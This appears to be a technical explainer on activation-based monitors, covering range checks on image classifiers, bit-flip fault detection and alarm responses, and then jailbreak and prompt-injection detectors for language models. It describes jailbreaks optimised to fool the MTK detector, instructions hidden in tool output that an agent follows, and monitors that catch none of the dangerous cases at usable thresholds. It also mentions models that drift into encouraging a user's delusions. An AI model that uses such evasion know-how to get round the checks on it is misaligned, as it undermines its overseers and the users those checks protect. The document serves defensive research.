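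This guarantee requires more held-out images when attacks are rare. Suppose a batch of 10,000 inputs contains one attack, and the operator wants at most 10% of alarms to be false. To flag only the attack, the procedure needs the attack's p value to be at most 0.1/10,000, or 0.00001. With n held-out images, p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so the operator needs at least 99,999 images, and the attack must score higher than all of them. If the batch contains 100 attacks and the check ranks them all above the ordinary inputs, the required p value rises to 0.001, and 999 held-out images could be enough.

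## What does checking cost, and what should happen after an alarm?

OBSan's forward check roughly doubles a network's running time, while its backward check adds little. Chen and colleagues' main technique for speeding up the program also makes the forward check miss many more corrupted images. Damaged memory or an unwanted input can trigger an alarm, so the right response depends on the cause and on how much harm an unnecessary response would do.

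### Running time

Chen and colleagues timed their three CIFAR-10 classifiers on a powerful desktop processor. The backward check covered only the last layer. The table gives the time per image and how much it changed from the time without checks.

| Network | No checks | Forward check | Backward check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.22 ms | 3.28 ms (+169%) | 1.30 ms (+7%) |
| GoogLeNet | 3.79 ms | 5.75 ms (+52%) | 4.36 ms (+15%) |
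| DenseNet121 | 2.65 ms | 6.45 ms (+143%) | 2.64 ms (no clear change) |

The OBSan paper gives the forward check's average slowdown as 121% in one place and 102% in another. The 121% is the average of the three percentages, and the 102% comes from comparing the average times.

The time the forward check adds depends much more on the number of layers than on the number of neurons. The check added about 2 ms to both ResNet50 (54 layers) and GoogLeNet (56 layers), although ResNet50 has almost four times as many neurons. It added 3.8 ms to DenseNet121, which has 121 layers. In all three networks, that is between 0.03 and 0.04 ms per layer.

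The same pattern appears in ResNet50, where removing checks from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the layers reduced the added time by 19%, 43%, 60% and 81%. The share of neurons without checks rose much faster, to 94% at the last step. An owner who needs a faster forward check should therefore skip whole layers, since checking fewer neurons in every layer may save little time.

The backward check is fast only when it is limited to the last layer. On ResNet50, checking the last two layers took 7.16 ms per image, and checking the last five took 47.13 ms. Chen and colleagues consider a backward check on every layer too slow to use.

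Some other detectors are also faster than the forward check. On ResNet50, GradNorm took 1.25 ms, DLA 1.40 ms and ViM 1.80 ms. ODIN took 79.66 ms because it works backwards through the whole network to alter the image, then runs the network again. Training DLA's extra classifiers took 55 minutes on average, while recording OBSan's ranges took about two minutes.

Checking one layer with a box monitor takes very little arithmetic. A layer of 84 neurons requires at most 168 comparisons per box, while computing ten class scores from the same activations takes 840 multiplications. Henzinger and colleagues report no significant overhead.

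OBSan's forward check made the compiled programs only 3% to 6% larger and lengthened compilation by only 8 to 14 seconds. All these measurements come from small photographs and a desktop processor, so an owner who plans to use a phone or an embedded device should time the program there.

### How quantisation hides the cost

Chen and colleagues report that, with their recommended settings, the forward check increases running time by an average of 47.65% and the backward check reduces it by an average of 34.23%. Their published table mislabels the backward check's results as the forward check's, an error they correct on the project's website.

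The time saved comes from quantisation, since the checks only add work. Quantisation replaces most of the network's decimal numbers with 8-bit integers, which processors can calculate with faster. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.4 percentage points on average. But the published percentages compare a quantised program with checks to an unquantised program without them. Measuring the time added by the checks alone requires quantising both programs.

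| Network and check | Quantised, no checks | Quantised, with check | Published change | Change due to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, forward | 0.76 ms | 2.19 ms | +80% | +188% |
| GoogLeNet, forward | 1.63 ms | 3.12 ms | −18% | +91% |
| DenseNet121, forward | 2.21 ms | 4.80 ms | +81% | +117% |
| ResNet50, backward | 0.76 ms | 0.82 ms | −33% | +8% |
| GoogLeNet, backward | 1.63 ms | 1.67 ms | −56% | +2% |
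| DenseNet121, backward | 2.21 ms | 2.28 ms | −14% | +3% |

The forward check more than doubles the average running time of the quantised networks, even when a fifth of the layers are not checked. Quantisation speeds up the network much more than it speeds up the checks. For ResNet50, it cut the network's own time from 1.22 to 0.76 ms, but cut the time added by the full set of forward checks only from 2.06 to 1.81 ms.

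Running both checks on the quantised ResNet50 took 3.03 ms. This is close to the sum of the two programs' separate times, 2.19 and 0.82 ms, as if the network had run twice for each image. If the checks shared one run, the total should be about 2.25 ms.

### Faster programs that miss more

Quantisation made the forward check much worse at detecting corrupted images. The table gives miss rates before and after quantisation, with checks on every layer.

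| Network | Corrupted images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 10.57% → 61.13% | 2.35% → 0.00% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.06% → 25.07% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.32% → 27.05% | 0.01% → 6.78% |

Chen and colleagues explain that quantisation is designed to preserve results for ordinary inputs, so it can move unusual values closer to normal ones. Suppose a layer's activations reach 10 on the calibration data, and the program divides the interval from 0 to 10 into 256 levels. If a patch of noise produces an activation of 30, the program stores it as 10, the highest level. A neuron whose normal range ends at 10 then shows no violation, and the next layer also receives 10 instead of 30. OBSan's version keeps some intermediate results at full precision, so this would not happen everywhere.

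The backward check also got worse on DenseNet121, where its miss rate rose from 0.02% to 9.64% for adversarial examples and from 55.02% to 73.62% for chest X-rays. It changed little on the other two networks. Chen and colleagues used the same threshold settings throughout and suggest that owners tune them for each network.

Removing checks carries a different risk because more adversarial examples can go undetected. In the earlier comparison of layers, ResNet50's forward check missed 0.82%, 28.21% and 99.42% of adversarial examples when 20%, 40% and 60% of the layers had no checks. The following table compares some of these results with the time saved.

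| Forward check on ResNet50 | Time | Missed corrupted images | Missed adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 3.28 ms | 10.57% | 2.35% |
| 20% of layers removed | 2.88 ms | 1.90% | 0.82% |
| 60% of layers removed | 2.05 ms | 0.00% | 99.42% |
| Quantised, 20% removed | 2.19 ms | 49.79% | 0.20% |
| Quantised, 40% removed | 1.81 ms | 32.98% | 24.13% |

Chen and colleagues recommend quantising the network and removing the checks from a fifth of its layers. With those checks removed, quantising saves 0.69 ms per image compared with full precision, but raises the miss rate for corrupted images from 1.90% to 49.79%. That is a poor choice for an owner who mainly wants to catch corrupted images. Any owner should measure the miss rates of the final compiled program, because results from the original network may no longer apply.

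### When the hardware is at fault

A range check can also detect memory errors, such as bits flipped by cosmic radiation or electrical interference. *Weight faults* affect the network's stored weights and last until the program reloads the weights. *Neuron faults* affect intermediate values, which the program overwrites when it processes the next input.

One flipped bit can have an enormous effect because of how computers store decimal numbers. The usual 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the number's scale) and 23 for the digits. Most weights are close to zero, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit in a weight of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

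Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested range checks on such faults. They used 143,000 training images to record activation limits for each layer of three image classifiers. They then flipped one random bit at a time and raised an alarm if any checked layer went out of range. The alarm caught at least 98.9% of the faults that changed a correct label, and between 78% and 98% of alarms came from faults that changed the label. Most of the other alarms for weight faults came from runs that produced infinite or undefined values, while most of those for neuron faults came from harmless faults.

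The test images triggered no alarms when the memory was intact. With only about 1,000 images, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A single violation works well as an alarm here because the faults that matter usually produce values far outside the limits.

OBSan's violation count is less suited to this purpose because it doesn't measure how far a value is out of range, so a fault confined to the small output layer could go unnoticed.

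#### Telling memory faults from bad images

*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that detects errors and identifies their cause from how activations change. A memory fault usually makes a few values extremely large, whereas noise, blur or low contrast shifts many values slightly. Checking each neuron against its own range can miss these slight shifts.

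The monitor works in four steps:

1. Add up the activations in each channel of a layer.
2. Sort these sums and take the lowest, the highest and nine evenly spaced values in between.
3. Compare each of the 11 values with its range on ordinary images.
4. Pass the results to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests learned from examples of ordinary and faulty runs.

Geissler and colleagues found that two to four of these values, from two or three layers, were nearly as informative as the full set. One layer usually had to be near the output, to catch memory faults late in the network, and another in the first half, to recognise bad images. They report up to about 96% precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and 98% recall (the share of errors caught) for the monitor.

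These figures depend on how common faults were in the test. About two thirds of the data were faulty, so a precision of 96% and a recall of 98% imply false alarms on about 8% of the fault-free inputs. In normal use, where faults are rare, most alarms would be false. The decision tree was also trained on the same kinds of fault that appeared in the test, so other kinds may be harder to detect.

The time the monitor adds varies widely between networks. Its smallest versions added 0.3% to 1.6% to the running time of three object detectors, which find and label several objects in each image. They added 10.7% to the running time of ResNet50 and 53.8% to that of AlexNet, a classifier with far fewer layers than ResNet50.

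#### Deliberate bit flips

An attacker can flip bits on purpose with a Rowhammer attack, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and changes their contents. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that compiled networks are especially exposed because the attacker can change the program's code as well as its weights. In 13 compiled classifiers, an average of 2.9% of the code bits could each reduce the network to guessing if flipped.

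BitShield, whose developers include all three creators of OBSan, checks almost the same gradient length as OBSan's backward check. It records the smallest, average and largest lengths on the training data, then widens the range at both ends:

lower limit = smallest − e × (average − smallest)

upper limit = largest + e × (largest − average)

With the default e of 0.3, training lengths that run from 9 to 14 and average 12 give limits of 8.1 and 14.6. The check increased running time by 2.47% on average. The largest increase was 8.22%, for a classifier with 1,000 classes, because its last layer has many more weights.

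A second mechanism protects the check from attacks on its own code. The program calculates a checksum, a number that changes when the code changes, and uses it as a key to unlock values that the gradient calculation needs. If an attacker alters the code, the key is wrong and the gradient length will probably be abnormal.

In simulated attacks, BitShield stopped 97.51% of attempts. This is an average over two kinds of attack on code, which never succeeded, and one on weights, which succeeded 7.48% of the time. Without protection, the attack on weights succeeded 96.24% of the time. About a third of all attempts failed because the attacker found no suitable bits to flip. Attackers who avoided most of the weights that influence the check succeeded up to 15.29% of the time. The simulation gave attackers some advantages, such as perfect control over where the program sits in memory, but a more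 skilful strategy might still do better.

With its default setting, BitShield raised no false alarms on ordinary test images in two networks. It also flagged only 1.32% and 0.01% of images from other datasets, which is deliberate because an alarm should indicate damaged memory. OBSan's narrower range flagged about 35% of the X-rays on ResNet50, but also 6.11% of ordinary photographs. The two tools measure length differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but an owner has to choose the range for a particular problem.

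### What to do after an alarm

Geissler and colleagues estimate the risk from each kind of fault with a formula that gives detection and response equal weight:

risk = P(fault) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(successful response))] × severity

If a check detects 99% of faults but the response works only half the time, the term in square brackets is 0.01 + 0.50 = 0.51. Improving detection to 100% would barely reduce the risk, while a better response could reduce it a great deal.

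#### Look for the cause

An operator could use the different lifetimes of faults to narrow down the cause:

1. Run the same input again. If the alarm disappears, the cause was probably a neuron fault.
2. If the alarm returns, run some stored inputs that have never set it off. Alarms on these suggest damaged weights, so the program should reload them.
3. If the stored inputs pass, the original input is probably unusual.

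This procedure adds few extra runs if alarms are rare. It cannot tell a corrupted image from an attack. The second step may also miss a weight fault that affects only some inputs, so the procedure would need testing with realistic faults.

#### Repair the values

The program can replace abnormal values and carry on. Geissler and colleagues compared several ways to do this. The table shows how three of them would change an activation whose upper limit is 10.

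| Method | Value of 15 | Value of 10⁶ | Value of 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger: replace with the limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clipper: replace with zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backflip: estimate the value before the flip | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Ten faults in the sign or exponent bits made at least half of the previously correct labels wrong when the faults were in the weights, and at least 32% when they were in the activations. Clipper and Backflip reduced the share to about 1% or less. Ranger was much weaker against weight faults in the two networks with fewer layers. This may be because a damaged weight can corrupt many values in a channel, and setting them all to the limit leaves a strong false signal.

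Geissler and colleagues also considered how harmful the remaining errors would be. In a test with traffic-camera images, they counted an error as critical if it made an object seem less vulnerable, such as labelling a pedestrian as a car or as background. The most common critical error caused by weight faults was labelling pedestrians as cars, and Clipper and Backflip prevented more than 99% of these errors. Across all the methods, the share of remaining errors that were critical was about the same as without protection, or lower.

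Repair makes sense for a memory fault because the input is sound and has a correct label. Clipping also disabled many of the backdoor triggers discussed earlier. But clipping can do harm when the input is unfamiliar. A chest X-ray given to a classifier of animals and vehicles has no correct label, and clipping its activations might only make the wrong answer look normal.

#### Use a fallback

Some faults produce infinite or undefined values, which these methods cannot repair. Geissler and colleagues assume that the system then repeats the calculation or switches to a fallback, such as another classifier or an emergency stop. They treat these events mainly as a loss of availability, which is reasonable for a traffic camera, but a car that stops suddenly on a fast road creates a new danger.

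BitShield deliberately crashes the program if its code no longer matches the stored checksum. As in AddressSanitizer, the crash is justified because any change to the code is a fault by definition. An abnormal gradient only raises an alert, and images do not alter the code, so an attacker cannot shut down the service just by sending strange images.

#### Withhold the answer or ask a person

Withholding the answer helped against attackers who repeatedly query an online service, though it helped less when they made small changes. It also denies an ordinary user a result whenever there is a false alarm. This may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, where the user can try again, but not for a machine that needs an answer within a fraction of a second.

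Chen and colleagues suggest that people review flagged inputs afterwards to identify false alarms. In a service that processes a million ordinary images a day, at OBSan's average rates with the recommended settings, the forward check would flag about 16,700 images and the backward check 68,000. At five seconds per image, reviewing them would take 23 hours of work a day for the forward check and 94 for the backward check. A smaller service could review every alarm, but a large one would have to review a sample or start with the most extreme cases. If the network's answer has already taken effect, the review can only help prevent later errors.

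### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Even an accurate alarm can be useless if nothing can be done in time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *RESCUE*, using simulated robot arms controlled by models that combine vision, language and action. They saved the simulation's state at regular intervals, then returned to the same moment many times to compare responses. Their alarms were not range checks, but an operator of range checks must also decide how to respond to an alarm.

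For one model, 66 attempts ended in failure. In 14 of them, the robot would probably have succeeded from some earlier moment by continuing under slightly different conditions. That number rose to 33 with a fixed recovery routine of pausing and pulling the arm back, so whether an alarm came early enough depended on which response was available. However, the routine made success less likely in some other conditions.

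Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when it pays to stop the robot and start again. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, while stopping a good one wastes a reset and requires another attempt. In simplified form, the two balance when

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × s / c

where p is the share of attempts that fail, s is the average saving per failed attempt, and c is the cost of one unnecessary stop. Suppose 5% of attempts fail, the alarm saves half the cost of a reset per failure, and an unnecessary stop costs 1.5 resets. The break-even rate is 0.05/0.95 × 0.5/1.5, or about 1.8%. Above that, it would be cheaper never to intervene.

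In the simulations, the break-even rate was only about 2% to 3%, even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately. With one real monitor, set to a target false alarm rate of 5%, each completed task cost more than it did with no monitor. The real monitors did better on standard measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed that they were better than never intervening.

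These limits apply to robots that lose only time when they fail. If a failure can injure someone, preventing it is worth far more, and a much higher false alarm rate may be acceptable. A quicker response to alarms also raises the acceptable rate. In the example above, if the robot could respond by taking another picture in a tenth of the time lost to an unnecessary stop, and this saved as much time per failure as stopping does, the break-even rate would rise from 1.8% to about 18%.

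## Does range checking work in large language models?

Range checks need substantial changes to monitor a large language model, and even then they detect unusual processing rather than harmful requests. In 2026 tests, a detector that learned mainly from ordinary prompts caught 95% of one kind of attack at a false alarm rate of 5%. Setting a minimum value for one combination of activations cut harmful answers to another kind of attack by nearly 60%. But that minimum was set using English text and would also alter ordinary answers in 30 other languages. A different monitor had a good overall score but caught none of 38 dangerous cases at a usable alarm setting.

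### Why the image-classifier design does not carry over

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next one. Each layer produces a vector of activations for each token. In a model with 32 layers and 4,000 activations per vector, a 500-token prompt produces 64 million activations. By comparison, the largest network in the OBSan tests had 26,570 neurons to check.

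The violation count depends on the length of the prompt. If one activation in a million falls outside its range on ordinary text, a 500-token prompt has 64 violations on average and a 5,000-token prompt has 640. A threshold that suits short questions would flag long but harmless documents. Dividing the count by the number of tokens corrects this, but makes an attack that affects only a few tokens harder to detect.

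A language model also has no short list of classes that could each have their own ranges. It may write a poem, a computer program or a medical explanation. Ranges wide enough to cover all of these may exclude very little.

Some activations are also enormous in ordinary use. Mingjie Sun and others named these "massive activations" in 2024, and they can make a single range for all tokens almost useless. Suppose one position in the vector is about 1,000 at the first token of every prompt and between −2 and 2 at all later tokens. Its recorded range is then −2 to 1,000. If an attack raises the value to 50 at the 200th token, 25 times the ordinary maximum for later tokens, the check misses it. A separate range for the first token would solve the problem in this example, but the developer has to know where the large values occur.

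A check on the length of the whole vector has the same weakness. If the other 3,999 activations are all 1, the length is about 1,002. Doubling those 3,999 activations raises it only to about 1,008.

### Three kinds of monitor

Researchers use the activations of language models in three main ways:

- A *range or distance check* learns what ordinary prompts look like inside the model and raises an alarm when a new prompt differs too much.
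- An *attack classifier* learns from labelled examples of unwanted and ordinary text.
- An *activation limit* keeps values within a normal range while the model writes, with or without an alarm.

Attack classifiers flag prompts whose activations resemble those that known attacks produce, so they do not use out-of-bound behaviour in the strict sense. They can flag a prompt whose activations are all within their normal ranges, and they can miss a new kind of attack, however unusual its activations are.

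### Detecting jailbreaks by their neighbours

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give an answer that it was trained to refuse. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, present a detector, MTK for short, that compares each new prompt with stored ones:

1. Run 800 ordinary and 800 openly harmful prompts through the model, and store the activations of the last token at every layer.
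2. At each layer, sort the 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from the new one.
3. Record the average rank of the ten nearest ordinary prompts.
4. Pass the list of ranks, one per layer, to an anomaly detector that has learned only from ordinary prompts.

If the ten nearest stored prompts are all ordinary, they have ranks 1 to 10, an average of 5.5. If 30 harmful prompts are nearer than any ordinary one, the ten nearest ordinary prompts have ranks 31 to 40, an average of 35.5. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary prompts tend to stay near other ordinary prompts throughout the network. Jailbreaks tend to be near harmful prompts in some layers and move closer to ordinary ones in later layers.

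Taking one token per prompt removes the effect of length, and using ranks makes layers with different scales comparable. MTK is closest to a distance check, but it isn't a pure one. It uses harmful prompts as reference points, though it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK against ten jailbreak attacks on four models and compared it with seven other detectors. The table gives the average AUROC, where random guessing scores 50%.

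| Model | MTK | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 94.0% | 84.8% (SelfDefend) |
| Llama3-8B | 94.4% | 83.7% (SelfDefend) |
| Mistral-7B | 95.3% | 84.8% (SelfDefend) |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.3% | 89.5% (HiddenDetect) |

SelfDefend asks another language model to judge the prompt. HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations match a direction associated with refusals.

In a separate test on Llama2-7B, MTK had a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary prompts and caught 95% of jailbreaks from GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. It flagged 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. SelfDefend caught 99% of the jailbreaks but flagged 55% of these harmless prompts.

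These results may be somewhat optimistic. Some of the stored prompts and the requests behind the test jailbreaks both came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, although Zhang and colleagues state that the stored and test prompts come from different datasets. The harmless test prompts with alarming words came from the same collection as 200 of the stored prompts. When each half of the stored set came from a single collection, the average AUROC was only 88.0%.

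A detector's measured performance also seems to depend heavily on the choice of ordinary prompts. In the test at a 5% false alarm rate, a detector called GradCuff caught 90% of the GCG jailbreaks, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. In the main comparison, its AUROC for the same attack and model was 57.0%. The two tests used different ordinary prompts, which may explain the gap. An operator therefore needs to test a detector on prompts from the intended service.

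#### When the attacker knows about the detector

Zhang and colleagues also optimised jailbreaks to fool MTK and the model at the same time. MTK still caught 85% of these on Vicuna-7B and 76% on Llama2-7B, at false alarm rates of 4% and 5%. In the same study, four other monitors of this kind detected between 0% and 28% of adaptive attacks.

MTK's advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker cannot follow their gradient and has to optimise a substitute. As with OBSan's violation count, an attack may fail only because the substitute guided it poorly, and the three substitutes that Zhang and colleagues tried do not rule this out.

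### What a range check misses in a sequence

A range check ignores the order of values, but order can carry information in text. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, study how a model's uncertainty changes from one token to the next. They convert the activations of an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, then calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

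H is zero if one token is certain and high if many tokens are about equally likely. The best-performing score for two of the three models is the share of steps at which H moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Unlike the minimum, maximum and mean, this score depends on the order of the values. For example, the sequences 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, 5, 3, 4 contain the same numbers, but the first falls at all three steps and the second at only one.

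This score is neither a range check nor a trained classifier, but it needs some labelled data because the typical direction differs between models. The direction is downwards for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and upwards for Gemma-7b. The table compares the score with average entropy on one pair of datasets, using a layer about two thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | AUROC, average entropy | AUROC, direction of change |
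|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-7b | 61.7% | 74.1% |

Across six pairs of datasets, the direction of change gave an average AUROC of 94.1% for both Llama and Qwen and 75.9% for Gemma. But when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style, the averages fell to between 34.8% and 43.6%. This is worse than guessing, because these harmless prompts tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

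Nikolenko and colleagues tested the models on collections of harmful requests, although the paper's title refers to jailbreaks, and they did not check whether the models complied. They report no false alarm rate and no comparison with other detectors, and they describe the signal as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. Their result is useful evidence that checking average values can discard important information.

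### Classifiers that learn from examples

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) train classifiers on activations from labelled jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. They arrange the activations in a three-dimensional table of prompts, tokens and vector positions, then reduce it to a few patterns. A separate classifier for each layer measures how well these patterns distinguish the two kinds of prompt. When a new prompt arrives, the program skips the layers that show the strongest signs of a jailbreak.

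On a version of Llama 3.1 8B, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of ordinary prompts. On the other 6%, the intervention changed answers that needed no correction, which is comparable to a false alarm. Kadali and Papalexakis used a model with its safety training disabled to separate their method's effect from the model's own refusals. The result therefore does not show how much the method would add to a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

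Classifiers can also detect specific concepts. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, argue that detectors trained on broad collections of misuse raise too many false alarms. A hate-speech detector, for example, may flag a harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. They train a classifier to recognise narrower elements, such as making a threat or asking for personal information, and write rules that combine them. Under one rule for phishing, the system refuses if the model is creating content that directs somebody to click a link, grant access or give personal information.

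A range check cannot express such a rule, because neither writing an email nor asking someone to click a link is unusual. But to use such rules, developers must name the elements in advance and write or generate example texts for each.

### Holding a model near its usual character

An activation limit can apply to a combination of activations instead of to each one separately. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) limit a single combination that reflects how closely a model keeps to its usual role as an assistant. They had models answer questions both normally and as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. They then subtracted the average activations of the role-played answers from those of the normal answers to get a direction, v, called the Assistant Axis.

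The position of an activation vector h along this axis is its projection, ⟨h, v⟩, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the projection is below a limit τ, the program raises it to τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the minimum projection τ is 3. The vector h = (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is 1 too low, so the program adds v once. This gives (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. A vector with a projection of 5 stays as it is. Lu and colleagues call this method activation capping, although it sets a minimum. The method can correct a vector whose individual activations are all ordinary but form an unusual combination.

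They set τ using 912,000 normal and role-played responses. Of the four percentiles they tried, the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. That percentile is also close to the average position of normal answers, so the limit probably adjusts many harmless answers slightly. An alarm at that level would go off constantly, but a limit can work there because a small adjustment may do little damage.

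#### Benefits and costs

Lu and colleagues tested the limit on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without the limit, 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts produced harmful answers, depending on the model. When the models received the harmful questions without the character instructions, the rate was 0.5% to 4.5%.

Capping eight layers of Qwen 3 32B or 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some settings raised them slightly. A 60% reduction from the original rates would still leave about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working.

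Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations in which a model had gradually begun to encourage a simulated user's delusions or isolation. With capping, the model responded more cautiously and suggested contact with other people. These results are encouraging, but they come from a few selected conversations, and real users may behave differently.

Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit using the same jailbreaks and ability tests on which they report the main results, so performance on new prompts may be worse. None of the ability tests measured creative writing, which often involves playing a character. They compared the capped models only with uncapped versions, so the experiment does not show whether capping works better than other defences. Both models were open-weight and ran without a reasoning mode. Lu and colleagues note that larger commercial models, and those trained to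 reason, may represent the assistant differently.

### Unusual prompts are not always harmful

The Assistant Axis can also measure how far a conversation has moved a model from its usual position. Help with coding or writing kept the models near that position. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved them much further away, even when the user was not attempting a jailbreak.

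Distance from the usual position only roughly indicates harm. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B to play a role, then asked it a harmful question. The correlation between the model's position in the first answer and the rate of harmful second answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant role, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

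A monitor has to deal with all four combinations of unusual and harmful. These invented examples illustrate them:

| | Ordinary activations | Unusual activations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A request to correct a spreadsheet formula | A cooking question in Swahili |
| Harmful | A plainly worded request for a phishing email | The same request within an elaborate role-play |

A range check may miss a plainly worded request for a phishing email. Models see many such requests in safety training, so processing and refusing one may be routine. Attack classifiers are better suited to these requests because they learn to recognize harmful text, whether or not it is unusual.

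#### Ranges set in English

Rare languages are a practical example of harmless but unusual input. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) compared the normal position of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages with the activation-capping limit that Lu and colleagues had set in English. Only the English average was above the limit. Capping would therefore alter the model's average state in all 30 other languages, generally most in those with the least text online.

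The axis also differs between languages. Yoo and colleagues compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity to the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate measurements of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference from English. The prompts were machine translations that no person had checked, which may have contributed to the difference.

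Yoo and colleagues measured where the limit falls in each language, but not how capping affects the answers. Capping might make Swahili answers worse or safer. Earlier research found that models are more likely to comply with a harmful request when it is translated into a less common language, so an unusual state may sometimes indicate weaker safety training even if the user means no harm.

Setting a separate range for each language would probably reduce false alarms, as Yoo and colleagues suggest. But it would require enough calibration data in every language and a rule for prompts that mix languages. An attacker could also look for the language with the most permissive range.

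### From a good score to a usable alarm

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at an acceptable false alarm rate. Suppose a monitor scores 100 safe runs and ten unsafe ones. Eight safe runs score higher than every unsafe run, and the other 92 score lower. The AUROC is 92%, but a threshold that allows only five false alarms catches none of the unsafe runs.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for a language-model agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Attackers hid instructions in the tools' output, and a monitor read the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would follow them. The monitor was a trained classifier rather than a range check, but both need an alarm threshold.

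One version had an AUROC of 92.15%, but with its threshold set in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the hidden instructions at least once. With the threshold set for 10%, it caught four. Two other versions raised too many false alarms, with rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds set for 10%. Gao calculated that chance alone would rarely produce even the smaller excess, so the calibration and test tasks probably differed.

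#### Count alarms per task

An agent may try a task several times or take many steps, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, over ten attempts and 64.2% over 20. Checking every token adds many more chances. At a rate of only 0.1% per token, a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance of a false alarm if the tokens were independent. Neighbouring tokens are related, so an operator should measure the false-alarm rate on whole answers or tasks.

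This also means that thousands of tokens from a few tasks cannot replace a larger number of separate tasks for calibration. Gao wanted 95% confidence that the true false alarm rate would stay below its limit. This is stricter than the guarantee of a basic conformal threshold, which limits the rate only on average. If the operator uses the highest score from n safe tasks as the threshold, the chance that more than 5% of future safe tasks exceed it is at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% only when n is at least 59. In a test with web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent groups of safe tasks. The monitor had an AUROC of 87.4%, but no threshold met the requirement, even for a limit of 10%.

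#### When activations help

The table gives results at the 5% setting for monitors that combined activations with information from the visible text. Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught | Actual false alarm rate | Caught using text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message involves high stakes | 95.7% | 64.2% | 0.7% | 37.8% |
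| Whether the model will refuse | 93.5% | 71.9% | 2.4% | 61.3% |
| Whether an agent will follow hidden instructions | 79.9% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

Adding activations helped considerably with high-stakes messages and refusals but did not help with hidden instructions. The threshold for high-stakes messages was the highest score among 69 calibration examples. More examples would probably have allowed a lower threshold, which would have caught more messages.

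A model computes its activations from the text it receives, so an ideal analysis of that text could find anything the activations reveal about a request. Activations are useful in practice because the model has already done much of that analysis. In Gao's test on a Qwen 7B model, recording one layer's activations added at most 0.067% to the running time, not counting the classifier that interprets them.
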